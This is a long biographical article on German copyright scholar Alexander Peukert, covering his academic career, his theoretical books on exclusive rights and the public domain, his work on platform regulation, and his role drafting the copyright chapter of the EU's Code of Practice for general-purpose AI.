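# Alexander Peukert: career, books and work on AI copyright

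## Who is Alexander Peukert, and how did he become a professor in Frankfurt?

Alexander Peukert (pronounced "Poikert") is a German legal scholar who works on copyright and the theory of intellectual property. He has been a full professor at Goethe University Frankfurt since 2009. He was little known outside German and European copyright law until 2024, when the European Commission appointed him co-chair of the working group that drafted the copyright rules of the EU's first Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The Code is voluntary, and providers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

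The appointment came late in a long and fairly conventional academic career. According to his Goethe University Frankfurt faculty page, *Prof. Dr. Alexander Peukert*, he has published five monographs, three large legal commentaries in several editions and more than 100 articles. Most of this work is unrelated to AI.

### Freiburg and Berlin

German law professors have usually studied law at university, passed a first state examination, and clerked for about two years in courts, public authorities and law firms before passing a second. The second examination qualifies them to work as judges or attorneys. Future professors also write a doctoral thesis and later a habilitation, a post-doctoral qualification that is usually a second large book. They then need a university to offer them a chair, which is known as a "call" (*Ruf*).

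Peukert was born in 1973, according to his entry in the library database EconBiz. He began studying law in Freiburg in 1993, passed the first state examination in 1998 and took his doctorate in 1999. His book *Die Leistungsschutzrechte des ausübenden Künstlers nach dem Tode* ("The Related Rights of the Performer after Death") was published in Baden-Baden the same year. It is very probably his doctoral thesis, because the date fits and German doctoral candidates have to publish their theses, although Grandjean (2021) cites it in *Die angemessene Vergütung ausübender Künstler im digitalen Zeitalter* without calling it one.

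Copyright protects the author of a song or play, while the singer or actor who performs it has a separate, related right in the performance. Both consist mainly of exclusive rights, which are legal powers to forbid others from using something in certain ways. Performers can, for example, forbid others to record a performance, to copy and distribute the recording, or to transmit the performance by loudspeaker or screen outside the room where it takes place, as University of Greifswald (2026) course materials explain. For sound recordings, these rights now expire after 70 years. Once no exclusive right covers something, it belongs to the public domain and anyone may use it. Peukert's German term for the public domain is *Gemeinfreiheit*, literally "common freedom". A thesis on what happens to performers' rights after death therefore also addresses how long a right to forbid should outlive the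 person it protects.

In December 1999 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in a case about the actress Marlene Dietrich that heirs can inherit the commercial side of a famous person's rights in their own name and image. Peukert, then still a legal clerk, objected in an article published in 2000. Schweers (2006), in *Die vermögenswerten und ideellen Bestandteile des Persönlichkeitsrechts nach dem Tod des Trägers*, counts him among the scholars who rejected such inheritance, while several others favoured it. In 2022 Peukert published an essay looking back on the judgment.

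The sources differ slightly on Peukert's years in Berlin. Goethe University's current page, *Prof. Dr. Alexander Peukert*, gives a single span, 1999 to 2002, for the second state examination and his work as an attorney. *Alexander Peukert*, a profile on the website of Normative Orders, the Frankfurt research centre to which he belongs, lists a clerkship in Berlin and San Francisco from 1999 to 2001, ending with the examination, and then legal practice in Berlin from 2001 to 2002. The profile's version is preferable, partly because it is more detailed and partly because an older version of the faculty page, with the same title as the current one, also dates the examination to 2001. He therefore practised for about a year, in a firm that specialised in copyright and media law.

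### The Max Planck Institute in Munich

In 2002 Peukert moved to Munich as a senior research fellow at what was then the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law, where he headed the U.S. department. The institute has changed its name several times. In the 1990s it was the institute for "foreign and international" patent, copyright and competition law, according to a conference entry in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Prof. Dr. Dr.h.c. Adolf Dietz*. That older name describes the work well, because the institute's researchers compare legal systems, follow international treaties and comment on proposed legislation.

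From 2004 to 2019 he was also executive editor of the *International Review of Intellectual Property and Competition Law* (IIC), a job he kept for a decade after leaving Munich.

He also worked there on conflict of laws, the rules that determine which country's courts hear a cross-border case and which country's law they apply. These questions are persistently difficult in intellectual property because each state grants exclusive rights only for its own territory, while a picture on a website is visible almost everywhere. Between 2005 and 2011, Peukert belonged to the European Max Planck Group on Conflict of Laws in Intellectual Property (CLIP), which drafted model rules on both questions. Oxford University Press published the CLIP Principles with a commentary in 2013. Peukert wrote the comments on the preamble and, with the Dutch scholar Mireille van Eechoud, those on six articles.

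In 2008 the institute joined a political debate on the subject of Peukert's first book. The European Commission wanted to extend the protection of performers and sound recordings from 50 years to 95. Peukert co-wrote two statements in which the institute opposed the plan, one in English in IIC and one in German on the Commission's formal proposal. A 2011 EU directive still extended the term, but only to 70 years. The statements and the Dietrich article place Peukert early on among those who want a reason before the law creates or lengthens an exclusive right. In a 2008 essay he asked whether it is a mistake to believe that the highest possible level of copyright protection promotes creativity and competition.

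Also in 2008, Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich awarded him the habilitation for *Güterzuordnung als Rechtsprinzip*, a book of almost a thousand pages on how the law assigns goods to people.

### The Frankfurt appointment

Peukert's route to a chair was slightly unusual because it began with a junior post in a research project. Goethe University hosted "The Formation of Normative Orders", a Cluster of Excellence, which is a large research group that wins public funding in a national competition. Lawyers, philosophers, political scientists and others in the cluster studied how systems of rules arise and how people justify them. The cluster's funding application had included a junior professorship in the "Protection of Intellectual Property", with the prospect of a permanent position.

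Normative Orders' *Professorship of the Cluster of Excellence* sets out what happened next. Peukert took up the junior professorship on 1 November 2008. In the first half of 2009 he received calls to full professorships at the universities of Bonn, Siegen and Linz, in Austria, and declined all of them. In September 2009 Goethe University made him a tenured professor at the top grade of the German scale. Less than a year had passed since he started. It is reasonable to suppose that the outside offers hastened the promotion, as they often do in Germany, although the research centre does not draw that connection. (His Munich post officially runs to 2009 in all the published summaries, so the two jobs either overlapped or the dates are rounded.)

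The new chair was for civil and commercial law "with a focus on international intellectual property law". The university later changed this to civil, commercial and information law, the title he holds today. JurOA 2022's *Alexander Peukert*, a short biography from an open-access event, and DFG's *Professor Dr. Alexander Peukert*, a record kept by Germany's main research funder, both use the old name. The change may therefore date from 2022 or later, but this evidence is weak because biographical notes are often out of date.

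Peukert remained one of the cluster's principal investigators until 2019, and his work there went well beyond the usual scope of copyright law. In 2009 he did field research in Mali on how Western concepts of intellectual property interact with local cultural practices, and he ran a seminar on the theory of individual rights with the philosopher Christoph Menke. In another article from these years, he examined why otherwise law-abiding people ignore copyright on the internet.

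Peukert has also kept up the traditional work of his profession, which requires detailed knowledge of existing law. German lawyers rely heavily on commentaries, which explain a statute section by section, and courts regularly consult them. In the 2010 edition of a leading commentary on the German Copyright Act, Peukert took over sections from two older scholars, Adolf Dietz and Gerhard Schricker. Since its 17th edition, he has also continued a standard student textbook that Heinrich Hubmann founded and Manfred Rehbinder carried on before him. The 19th edition is Hubmann, Rehbinder and Peukert (2023), *Urheberrecht und verwandte Schutzrechte*.

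### Public roles

Since 2012 Peukert has been a member of the European Copyright Society, a group of academics who publish joint opinions on pending court cases and draft laws. He helped write its opinion in *Pelham v Hütter*, a dispute about whether musicians may sample a sound recording without permission, and its comment on the proposed Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He chaired the society in 2023 and 2024. Since 2011 he has also sat on the board of the German branch of ALAI, an international association that has long supported authors' rights.

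Peukert took on several official assignments in the same years as his work on the Code of Practice, mostly about contracts and money. He was lead legal expert on a study for the European Commission of how contracts transfer copyright and related rights (2023–2025). He also co-wrote a study for the German justice ministry, with the consultancy DIW Econ and the scholars Christian Handke and Martin Senftleben, on what authors earn from streaming platforms and from uses that copyright exceptions allow without their consent (2024–2025). German law has exceptions for private copying, teaching and research, among others, and in many cases the user or an intermediary still has to pay.

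In 2024 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin appointed Peukert chair of an arbitration board on authors' pay. German copyright law encourages associations of authors and the companies that use their works to agree on joint rules for fair pay. If the talks fail, a board can propose terms. The court names the board's chair when the two sides cannot agree on one.

### The Konstanz case

Peukert has also represented clients in court, and in his best-documented case his client lost. Since 2014 the German Copyright Act has given researchers a right of secondary publication. If public money paid for at least half of the research behind a journal article, its author may put the text online free of charge 12 months after it first appeared, even if the publisher holds the exclusive rights. Baden-Württemberg's higher education law of 2014 went further and required universities to make their academic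 staff use this right. In December 2015 the University of Konstanz became the first in Germany to impose such a duty.

Seventeen of the University of Konstanz's own teachers challenged the rule, according to its *Decision on the regulations on compulsory secondary publication rights not announced yet* (2017). One of their arguments, which appears in lecture slides from the university's *Pflicht zum Open Access?* (2024), was that federal law gives researchers a freedom that the state had turned into an obligation. The German constitution gives federal law priority over conflicting state law.

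Peukert represented the university (JurOA 2022). The role suited him because he had spent three years in a Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences working group on the future of scholarly communication and had written a paper on how the law could make open access the standard form of academic publishing.

The administrative court in Mannheim heard the case on 26 September 2017. It then suspended the proceedings and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the state law was valid, according to the University of Konstanz's *Can secondary publication rights be compulsory?*. On 24 March 2026 the constitutional court declared the duty unconstitutional because copyright is a matter for the federal legislature and Baden-Württemberg had no power to make this rule (BVerfG, 2026). That ground is narrower than a finding that compulsory open access violates academic freedom, but the ruling is still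 a clear defeat for the university. iRights.info's *Federal Constitutional Court* (2026) notes that it also directly affects other university statutes that rest on state law.

### Copyright and AI training

With the Code of Practice, Peukert moved into a different area of law. Developers copy very large collections of text, images and sound to train AI models. Copyright owners can forbid copying, so a developer in the EU needs either permission or an exception.

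Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, the exception at the centre of the debate, covers text and data mining (TDM). It lets anyone, including companies, copy works for automated analysis if they have lawful access to them. Rightholders can opt out by reserving the right for a work. For material on the open internet, the reservation must take a suitable form, such as one that machines can read. Publishers have begun to add opt-out notices. A copy of *Über die Regelung der Rechte der ausübenden Künstler* (2016), a journal article on performers' rights, now has a line on each page that forbids its use in AI systems, AI models or generative language models without separate permission. It is disputed whether a sentence in ordinary German is an effective opt-out. A separate exception, Article 3, covers scientific research by universities and similar bodies, and rightholders cannot opt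 out of it.

The AI Act does not change these rules, but it adds two duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for identifying and respecting opt-outs. The copyright rules that Peukert's group drafted deal with this duty. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the Commission's AI Office.

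## What do his main books argue?

Peukert published his three main theoretical books in 2008, 2012 and 2018, before the EU adopted either the text and data mining exception or the AI Act. They deal with exclusive rights in general. The 2008 book is about who may create such rights, the 2012 book about what stays free without them, and the 2018 book about what a copyright owner owns.

### Who may create a new exclusive right?

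Societies keep producing valuable things that have no legal owner. Electricity was once an example, and internet domain names are a later one. Peukert (2008), in *Güterzuordnung als Rechtsprinzip* ("The Assignment of Goods as a Legal Principle"), adds televised sport, the commercial use of a person's face, and virtual items that gamers sell to each other for real money. The legislature can grant an exclusive right by statute, but this takes time. Meanwhile, courts have to decide between people who claim the new good as their own and people who insist they are free to use it.

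No one disputes that German law lacks a written general clause giving every valuable good to whoever chiefly produced it. Peukert asks whether an unwritten principle has the same effect, and therefore whether courts may create exclusive rights that the legislature has not created.

Germany's highest courts have been inconsistent on this. The Reichsgericht, the supreme civil court until 1945, and later the Federal Court of Justice protected performances, sound recordings, broadcasts, plant varieties, computer programs and databases before statutes did. In 1955 the Federal Court of Justice held that the administrator of a bankrupt business could sell its secret, unpatented process, and that the buyer could stop the business from using it. But it refused to give the organisers of sports events an exclusive right to broadcast them. Organisers can still charge broadcasters by contract because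 they control access to the stadium.

The contrast is sharpest between domain names and the Marlene Dietrich case. A domain name holder has a contractual claim to have the address connected, and perhaps trade mark protection. The Federal Court of Justice and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to recognise a further right in the address itself. In the Dietrich case, however, the Federal Court of Justice recognised the heirs' commercial rights, although no statute provides for them either. The Constitutional Court accepted that ruling in 2006 as a legitimate development of the law. Three-judge panels made both constitutional decisions, and two judges sat on both panels.

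Before looking for the unwritten principle, Peukert defines what counts as assigning a good to someone. His standard is the ownership of physical things and the existing statutory rights in inventions, works and similar goods. The holder of such a right can use the good at will, exclude everyone else and transfer the right, and creditors can seize it. A court that grants all of this in effect creates a new exclusive right, whatever it calls the result. The inheritable rights in a celebrity's image meet this standard, because most German scholars consider them transferable within limits and open to seizure, like copyright.

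Much of the book then examines the rules a court might rely on, including tort, unfair competition, unjust enrichment, insolvency and the constitutional guarantee of property. Peukert finds no general authority in them to assign new goods. Inheritance law, for example, passes on what the dead person had but does not turn non-property into property.

The remaining argument is the moral intuition behind many of the judgments, that something worth money should belong to the person whose work produced it. Peukert denies that this intuition is a legal principle, because German law does not apply it consistently and he does not accept natural law as a substitute for legislation. Everyone else's equal freedom is also a legal principle, and it weighs against such ownership.

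Peukert's own theory gives individuals, courts and the legislature different powers. Individuals can bind each other by contract. Courts may protect a person's negative freedom against everyone by stopping others from interfering. Only the legislature may give someone positive control over a good against everyone. A court may therefore stop unwanted advertising that uses a person's face, but it may not turn the face into a tradable asset. Peukert considers the Dietrich case law an unconstitutional development of the law.

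The other side has serious arguments. The Constitutional Court reasoned that the legislature had not settled who should profit from a celebrity's image, so judges could. Walch, another German legal scholar, defended court-made substitutes for exclusive rights because the legislature itself keeps adding to the list. Peukert answers that the constitution binds the legislature, but judges must also follow the statutes, so they don't have the legislature's freedom to add rights. This is a good answer on the separation of powers, but the history fits his view less well. The legislature later put much of the court-made protection into statutes, which suggests that the courts had often found a real gap.

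Karl-Nikolaus Peifer (2010), who reviewed the book for the journal *Archiv für die civilistische Praxis*, found its questions highly topical and raised two more. He asked who controlled the profiles of dead users, which social networks had begun to put into a "memorial" state. He also asked whether a New York court should be able to approve a settlement between American publishers and Google that would in effect license orphaned and out-of-print books worldwide. Peukert's book covers only German law, but its reasoning suggests that a settlement can bind its parties, but only a legislature can change the rights of authors who never took part.

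Peukert published the German government's two submissions to the New York court in the Google case, with a commentary, in a 2010 issue of the copyright journal UFITA. UFITA's *Inhaltsverzeichnis* (2010) lists a review of his book by Haimo Schack, a leading copyright scholar, in the same issue.

### What stays free?

If courts may not create exclusive rights, whatever the legislature has not assigned stays free for everyone. Peukert's next monograph, *Die Gemeinfreiheit* (2012), is about this freedom. According to its subtitle, it covers the concept, function and legal doctrine of the public domain.

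Normative Orders, where Peukert wrote the book, describes the public domain as a "counter-narrative" to intellectual property. The term "intellectual property" contains a justification for protection, because most people think property deserves it. Protection can then become an end in itself, and the interest in access to knowledge gets too little attention. Peukert wanted to give that interest a legal theory of its own.

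Peukert's term *Gemeinfreiheit* names a freedom that people have, whereas the English term "public domain" suggests a territory and "knowledge commons" suggests a shared pasture. He distrusts such spatial pictures, and in *Kritik der Ontologie des Immaterialgüterrechts*, Peukert (2018) refers back to the earlier book for a discussion of them. When the copyright in a poem expires, the former owner loses the power to forbid its use, but the poem does not pass into public ownership.

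In a dispute, the person who wants to forbid a use therefore has to find a rule that supports the claim. Suppose the owner of an old castle wants to stop a photographer from selling postcards of it. The architect's copyright has expired, so the owner can rely only on ownership of the building. In his 2008 book, Peukert limits the ownership of physical things to rival uses, meaning uses that compete with the owner's. A photograph taken from the street doesn't compete with the owner's use of the castle. Unless some other rule forbids it, the photographer is free to sell the postcards, even if they make a lot of money.

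In practice, few people have a reason to defend the public domain. A company will fight to keep a doubtful patent, while each of the many people the patent hinders may lose too little to sue. In 2011 Peukert proposed independent commissioners for the public domain, modelled on data protection officers. The comparison is imperfect because data protection officers defend the rights of identifiable people. A public domain commissioner would represent an interest that everyone shares, which is also the best argument for creating the post. One of Peukert's doctoral students studied another instrument, the proceedings by which a challenger can have an invalid right cancelled.

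The book had some readers abroad. Marketa Trimble reviewed it in English in 2013, and Peukert taught a course called "The Public Domain" at the University of Alicante from 2016 to 2019, according to Normative Orders. He restated the theory in English in a 2019 chapter, "A Doctrine of the Public Domain".

### Does a novel exist apart from its copies?

Peukert's best-known theoretical book is *Kritik der Ontologie des Immaterialgüterrechts* (2018). Ontology is the branch of philosophy concerned with what exists and in what way. While writing his habilitation, Peukert noticed that lawyers took the idea of an ownable immaterial object for granted, although it was far from clear what such an object was. In 2015 he joined a research group in Bielefeld on the ethics of copying, where he could discuss the problem with philosophers, and the book grew out of that work.

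Copyright lawyers distinguish a work from its copies. Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, for instance, exists as a manuscript, in millions of printed books and as digital files. On the usual view, the work is an abstract object separate from all of these and "merely accidentally embodied" in them, in the words of Peukert's *A critique of the ontology of intellectual property law* (the English edition). Philosophers who defend this view often call the work a "type" and its copies "tokens". For example, the letter A is a type, and every printed A is a token of it.

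The abstract object lets lawyers treat copyright like the ownership of things. Josef Kohler, who founded the German theory of intellectual property in the 19th century, said that people can have rights in immaterial goods just as they can own material ones. His main evidence was translation. A translated novel has different words and loses a good deal, yet something of the original survives, so Kohler concluded that something must lie behind the language. He called it the "imaginary image". In *Ontologie des Immaterialgüterrechts*, a paper that restates and defends the book, Peukert (2021) thinks that Kohler offers little more than forceful metaphors here.

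Peukert has a philosophical and a historical objection to the idea that works are abstract objects. The philosophical objection is that works lack the usual features of types. A type is supposed to exist whether or not anyone ever produces an instance of it, and to cause nothing. *The Trial* came into being because Kafka wrote it, and it has influenced other writers. Kafka asked Max Brod to burn his unpublished papers, and if Brod had burned the only manuscript before anyone copied or memorised it, the novel would no longer exist. Some philosophers reply that works are abstract types of a special kind. Peukert dismisses this as an attempt to save the belief in a world of ideal objects.

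The historical objection is that the idea of an abstract work is only about 200 years old. For centuries before that, rulers granted privileges that did not require an abstract work. In the 18th century, writers such as Edward Young in England and Karl Philipp Moritz in Germany began to claim that an author creates an ideal, self-contained whole that is more than the manuscript. Lawyers took up the idea. Peukert adds that the law can do without it, because even today related rights, such as those in a sound recording, do not depend on an abstract work.

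He replaces it with a theory from the American philosopher John Searle, who divides reality into brute facts and institutional facts. Brute facts, such as the existence of a piece of paper, do not depend on what people think. Institutional facts exist because people jointly recognise them. A ten-euro note, for example, is physically just paper, but it is money because people treat it as money. Peukert considers the abstract work an institutional fact, which has real effects because people have talked and thought for two centuries as if such works existed.

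What exists physically is a series of artefacts, meaning things that people have made. *The Trial* can illustrate the sequence:

1. Kafka fills pages with handwriting in 1914 and 1915. The pages are a new artefact.
2. Someone keeps them and gives them a name. Peukert calls such a named original the "master artefact".
3. Other people print, copy or imitate the text. If the results are similar enough, they get the same name, and Peukert calls them "secondary artefacts".

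The title *The Trial* is then a common label for many separate objects, like the word "chair". People often disagree about which objects the title applies to. Kafka left the novel unfinished, Brod ordered the chapters for the first edition of 1925, and later editors have presented the text differently. Peukert's own examples are films that exist in several versions, where people can disagree about which is the original, and radical stagings of classic plays, where they can disagree about whether the audience is still seeing the same play.

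On this account, an exclusive right regulates what people do. It attaches to the master artefact and restricts certain uses of secondary artefacts, such as printing and selling them. To resolve Kohler's translation problem, a judge then compares the German and French texts and decides whether they are similar enough for the author's right to cover both, without having to find an invisible core in each. The judge may well reach the same result as before, but it is clearer that someone has decided how far the right should reach.

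Peukert also thinks his account explains some oddities of the law. Copyright expires after a fixed term, unlike ownership of land. Under German law, someone who damages a physical thing must in principle restore it, but this hardly ever happens in intellectual property cases. Peukert argues that these differences are hard to explain if a work is simply another kind of object that somebody owns.

Peukert does not want to abolish copyright, and he keeps the exclusive right as its legal form. He mainly asks scholars to stop arguing as if abstract works existed and belonged to people as things do. He has called the book's title unfortunate because it suggests that he doubts the existence of the rights, when he is asking about their object.

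The legal philosopher Lorenz Kähler answered Peukert in a debate hosted by a research institute at Humboldt University in Berlin. Kähler sides with Kohler in regarding works as ideal objects. He places works in the same broad category as numbers, but distinguishes the two because people make works. Peukert replies that this is the same rescue attempt as before. He also objects that Kähler has him claiming that copyrights are artefacts, when his claim is about the objects that copyrights refer to.

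Peukert's reply to Kähler is not fully convincing. Allowing abstract objects that people can make and lose may be untidy, but that does not make it contradictory, and Peukert would have to show why no such category is possible. His historical argument is stronger because it does not depend on the metaphysics. If lawyers managed for centuries without the concept of an abstract work, they cannot claim that the nature of things requires it.

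### Works as commodities

Peukert gives a mainly economic explanation for why lawyers adopted an idea he regards as eccentric for its time. Under the old privileges, the ruler decided who could print a book or use a machine. As markets replaced this system, publishers and manufacturers needed something they could buy and sell. The idea of a work separate from any particular copy met this need and helped bring writing and inventing into capitalist production.

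Peukert takes much of this from the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi argued that a market society has to treat land, labour and money as commodities, although nobody produces them for sale. He called them "fictitious commodities". Peukert used the phrase as the title of a 2019 article in a Fordham University law journal that develops a theory of intellectual property from Polanyi's book. The abstract work fits the pattern well, because people trade it as if it were a finished product, although what we can observe is people writing and other people making copies.

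Normative Orders reports that he uses Polanyi to explain both how intellectual property arose and why it has kept expanding. Trade marks are a good example, and he wrote a separate essay on them in 2016. Until the late 20th century, most lawyers saw trade mark law as part of the rules on how competitors should behave. They now commonly treat the brand itself as an object that a company owns. The theory can explain this shift, but it can't settle which rights a legislature should keep, since a legal fiction may still be useful, as money is.

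### Textbook, commentaries and edited work

Peukert's other books are for more practical readers, mainly the students, judges and attorneys who use his textbook and commentaries. In Schricker and Loewenheim's commentary on the Copyright Act, he covers authors' moral rights, including the right to object to distortion of a work. Normative Orders also lists his chapters on technical copy protection in a copyright handbook, and about 350 pages of the 2021 edition of a commentary on unfair competition law that Peifer co-edits. In such texts he has to explain "work" as the statute uses the word, whatever his own view of what a work is. *The Law of Global Digitality* (2022), which he edited with Matthias Kettemann and Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, is a collection on law and the internet for researchers. His chapter covers how states and private companies govern intellectual property online across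 borders.

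## How did he come to AI copyright, and what did he help to write for the EU?

Peukert came to AI copyright through internet law. From 2016 he wrote about search engines and social networks, and increasingly about laws that make large companies police what other people put online. The AI Act works in a similar way.

### News extracts and deleted posts

In September 2016 the European Commission proposed a related right for press publishers. The right would have lasted 20 years and let publishers stop online services from copying and displaying their articles. Even extracts would have needed a licence. Peukert (2016), in *An EU related right for press publishers concerning digital uses*, examined the plan in light of similar laws in Germany and Spain. The internet industry association eco commissioned the study. According to its press release, *European Copyright Law* (2017), Peukert concluded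 that every version under discussion violated the fundamental rights of internet users, online services and small online-only news providers. He also thought the right unnecessary, because the media had never been more varied.

Online services had an obvious interest in this result, but Peukert already held this view in 2008, when he opposed longer protection for performers. The legislature did not follow him and gave press publishers a right in the 2019 copyright directive, although that right lasts two years and does not cover hyperlinks or very short extracts.

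He next wrote about deleted social media posts. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 (NetzDG) required large social networks to delete obviously criminal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other criminal posts usually within seven days. A user whose lawful post was deleted could only go to court. In *Gewährleistung der Meinungs- und Informationsfreiheit in sozialen Netzwerken*, Peukert (2018) proposed a "put-back" procedure and drafted the amendment for it.

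He presented a revised version to a committee of the German parliament, the Bundestag, in Peukert (2019), *Stellungnahme*. Users would have ten weeks to complain and would have to give their full name and address. The network would then have to restore an obviously lawful post within 24 hours. If it still saw grounds for deletion, it would have to refer the case to an independent body and accept that body's decision. The procedure would also cover posts deleted under a network's own terms of use, which matters because networks usually check those terms first and often never check the post against the statute.

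In 2021 the Bundestag gave users a right to have deletions reviewed, including deletions made under a network's own terms. The reform resembles Peukert's proposal but is weaker, since the network reviews its own decision. Several politicians had also called for procedures to restore deleted content, so it is hard to say how much he contributed.

In *Das Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, Peukert (2022) then looked at what the law had achieved. He described its approach as "meta" because it left the line between legal and illegal speech unchanged and required companies to run procedures for applying it. A network risked a fine only if its procedure failed as a whole. By mid-2020 the authorities had opened 1,462 cases and imposed one fine, of two million euros, on Facebook for hiding its complaint form. Peukert thought the law had probably had a larger indirect effect, by encouraging the networks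 to tighten their own rules.

By then the EU was about to adopt a similar approach in the Digital Services Act (DSA). In Verfassungsblog's *Five Reasons to be Skeptical About the DSA* (2021), Peukert objected that the draft burdened small firms while large platforms stayed free to decide what people may say. He wanted to limit automated blocking to manifestly illegal content. He considered the duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse" far too vague, and opposed any pressure to remove lawful "disinformation". He cited Facebook, which announced in February 2021 that it would remove claims that COVID-19 was man-made, and reversed the policy in May. He also feared a new bureaucracy that would know more about online communication than the platforms do, and would hold some of its meetings in secret.

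### What he means by "meta-regulation"

Peukert (2024) applied this thinking to copyright in a blog post, *Copyright and the meta-regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence*. The post appeared in June 2024, shortly before the AI Act came into force, and discusses the Act together with the DSA.

Copyright is a private right. If an AI company copies a photographer's picture without permission and no exception applies, the photographer can sue over that one picture, however careful the company usually is. Under the AI Act, an authority instead checks whether the company has procedures that generally work. One copied picture does not prove that they generally don't work, and the authority must also consider what is proportionate. Peukert calls this "meta-regulation" because the Act's duties are one level above copyright's exclusive rights. The duties serve the public interest,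 and codes of practice fill in the details.

EU copyright law consists largely of directives, which the member states turn into 27 national laws. But the AI Act requires a policy to comply with "Union copyright law", and Peukert asks whether this means one policy for the whole EU or a separate one for each member state.

He also expected power among rightholders to shift to collecting societies and large associations, which would speak for copyright as a whole because authorities can listen to only so many people. The individual author, he wrote, is "invisible in this abstract order of digitality". He offered no data for this prediction.

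### The Primer

Peukert discusses the AI Act more fully in *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act: A Primer* (2024), published in the journal *GRUR International*. It covers the history of the two copyright duties in Article 53, who must fulfil them, and how authorities enforce them.

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was a product safety law without copyright rules. In *The international reach of EU copyright through the AI Act*, Stieper and Denga attribute the later addition of such rules to public debate. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the European Parliament added a duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training material. The duty to have a copyright policy followed in the final negotiations.

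In the Primer, Peukert mainly argues that the legislature merged two different types of law. Culture Action Europe's *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act* explains in its summary that rightholders enforce copyright in the civil courts, while public authorities enforce the AI Act to make products safe and trustworthy. A company can therefore break one set of rules without breaking the other.

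The duties apply to anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market under their own name or trade mark. Providers outside the EU and providers of free, open-source models are included, as Peukert (2026), in *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union*, told an audience in Tokyo. (Whether EU copyright law also covers training abroad is a separate dispute.)

João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam who cites the Primer, goes further in his criticism. In *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (2025), he points out that the AI Act does not cover data mining by LAION, a German non-profit that compiles image datasets for AI training, unless LAION also provides models. Some of those who do the copying therefore escape the duties. He also argues that the present rules fail to secure fair pay for authors and performers, and favours collective licensing and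 bargaining. A better compliance policy would not solve the pay problem, because a company can respect every opt-out without paying anyone.

Enforcement is the weakest point for rightholders. The DSA allows claims for damages, although it is hard to prove that a poor procedure caused a particular loss. The AI Act mentions only a right to complain to an authority, and Peukert reads one of its recitals as suggesting that private parties have no other remedy. His reading is open to challenge. Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a blog post on German law, examines whether rightholders could sue under tort or unfair competition law. If they can't, they depend on the Commission to act.

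### Drafting the Code

In September 2024, the Commission asked independent experts to write the Code of Practice, rather than writing it itself or leaving it to the industry. Peukert had recently criticised this type of regulation, but he was one of the few people who had already analysed the copyright duties in detail, which probably helped him get selected.

According to Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, he co-chaired the working group on transparency and copyright with the computer scientist Nuria Oliver, who was responsible for transparency. His vice-chair for copyright was Céline Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa.

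The chairs had to turn many conflicting demands into one text. More than 400 companies, rightholders, researchers and other organisations responded to the first consultation, according to Goethe University's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*. Drafts followed in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, with written comments and online workshops in between. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, two months late, mainly because the chairs had to agree it with several Commission departments. The university writes that the Commission's influence "can hardly be overstated". Commission officials saw every draft before publication, and the Code needed the approval of the Commission and the member states to have any legal effect. Not every rule, therefore, necessarily reflects Peukert's own opinion.

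Many participants also asked for private meetings. Peukert published a diary of his meetings to guard against undue influence and damage to his reputation. Goethe University's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* has 34 entries, including six lectures and conference talks. At least nine entries are meetings with technology companies: two with OpenAI and one each with Adobe, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Midjourney, Hugging Face and Alibaba. Five are with rightholders: two with the German press agency dpa and one each with Getty Images, a confederation of music publishers and an association of scientific publishers. In late June 2025, he discussed the final version with the German, Italian and Finnish governments.

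Rightholders also took part in the workshops, so the imbalance does not show that the companies had more influence. But no individual author appears on the list, which fits what he had predicted the year before.

### What the copyright chapter requires

The chapter contains five measures. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date, and make specific people in the company responsible for it. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish a summary of the policy. Earlier drafts had demanded more openness, and COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, calls the change a missed opportunity in *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

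Measure 1.2 is about lawful access. A signatory's web crawlers, the programs that automatically visit and copy web pages, may not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also stay away from piracy sites. William Fry's *EU publishes final draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that earlier drafts required only "reasonable efforts" to do this. The final duty is stricter, but it applies only to websites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, commercial-scale infringers, so a new piracy site can escape it for some time.

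Measure 1.3 deals with opt-outs, and a small cookery website can illustrate it. The owner wants to appear in search results but does not want AI companies to train on the recipes. Like most websites, this one can have a plain text file called robots.txt, which tells crawlers where they may go. The owner adds two lines:

`User-agent: ExampleAIBot`
`Disallow: /`

The first line names a company's (invented) training crawler, and the second closes the whole site to it. If the company has signed the Code, it must do the following:

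1. It publishes information about its crawlers and how they handle robots.txt, so that the owner knows what to write. It also offers automatic updates, for example through a web feed.
2. Its crawler reads the file and leaves the recipes alone.
3. If the owner also marks the photographs with a machine-readable reservation, the company must identify and respect it, provided that the format meets the Code's conditions.

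If the company also runs a search engine, the Code encourages it to make sure that the opt-out does not directly harm the site's place in the search index. The Code does not require this, even though a small website may depend on search traffic.

A robots.txt file protects only the copy on its own website. If somebody reposts a recipe elsewhere, the owner cannot control the other site's robots.txt. Musicians and film producers have the same problem on a larger scale, because most of their work reaches the public through other companies' platforms. The third draft nevertheless made only robots.txt binding and asked for "best efforts" with other methods, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Office Publishes Third Draft of EU AI Act-Related General-Purpose AI* (2025). COMMUNIA reports that Peukert defended this by saying that robots.txt was the only international standard available. Both rightholders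 and COMMUNIA objected, and the final version also requires signatories to follow other suitable protocols.

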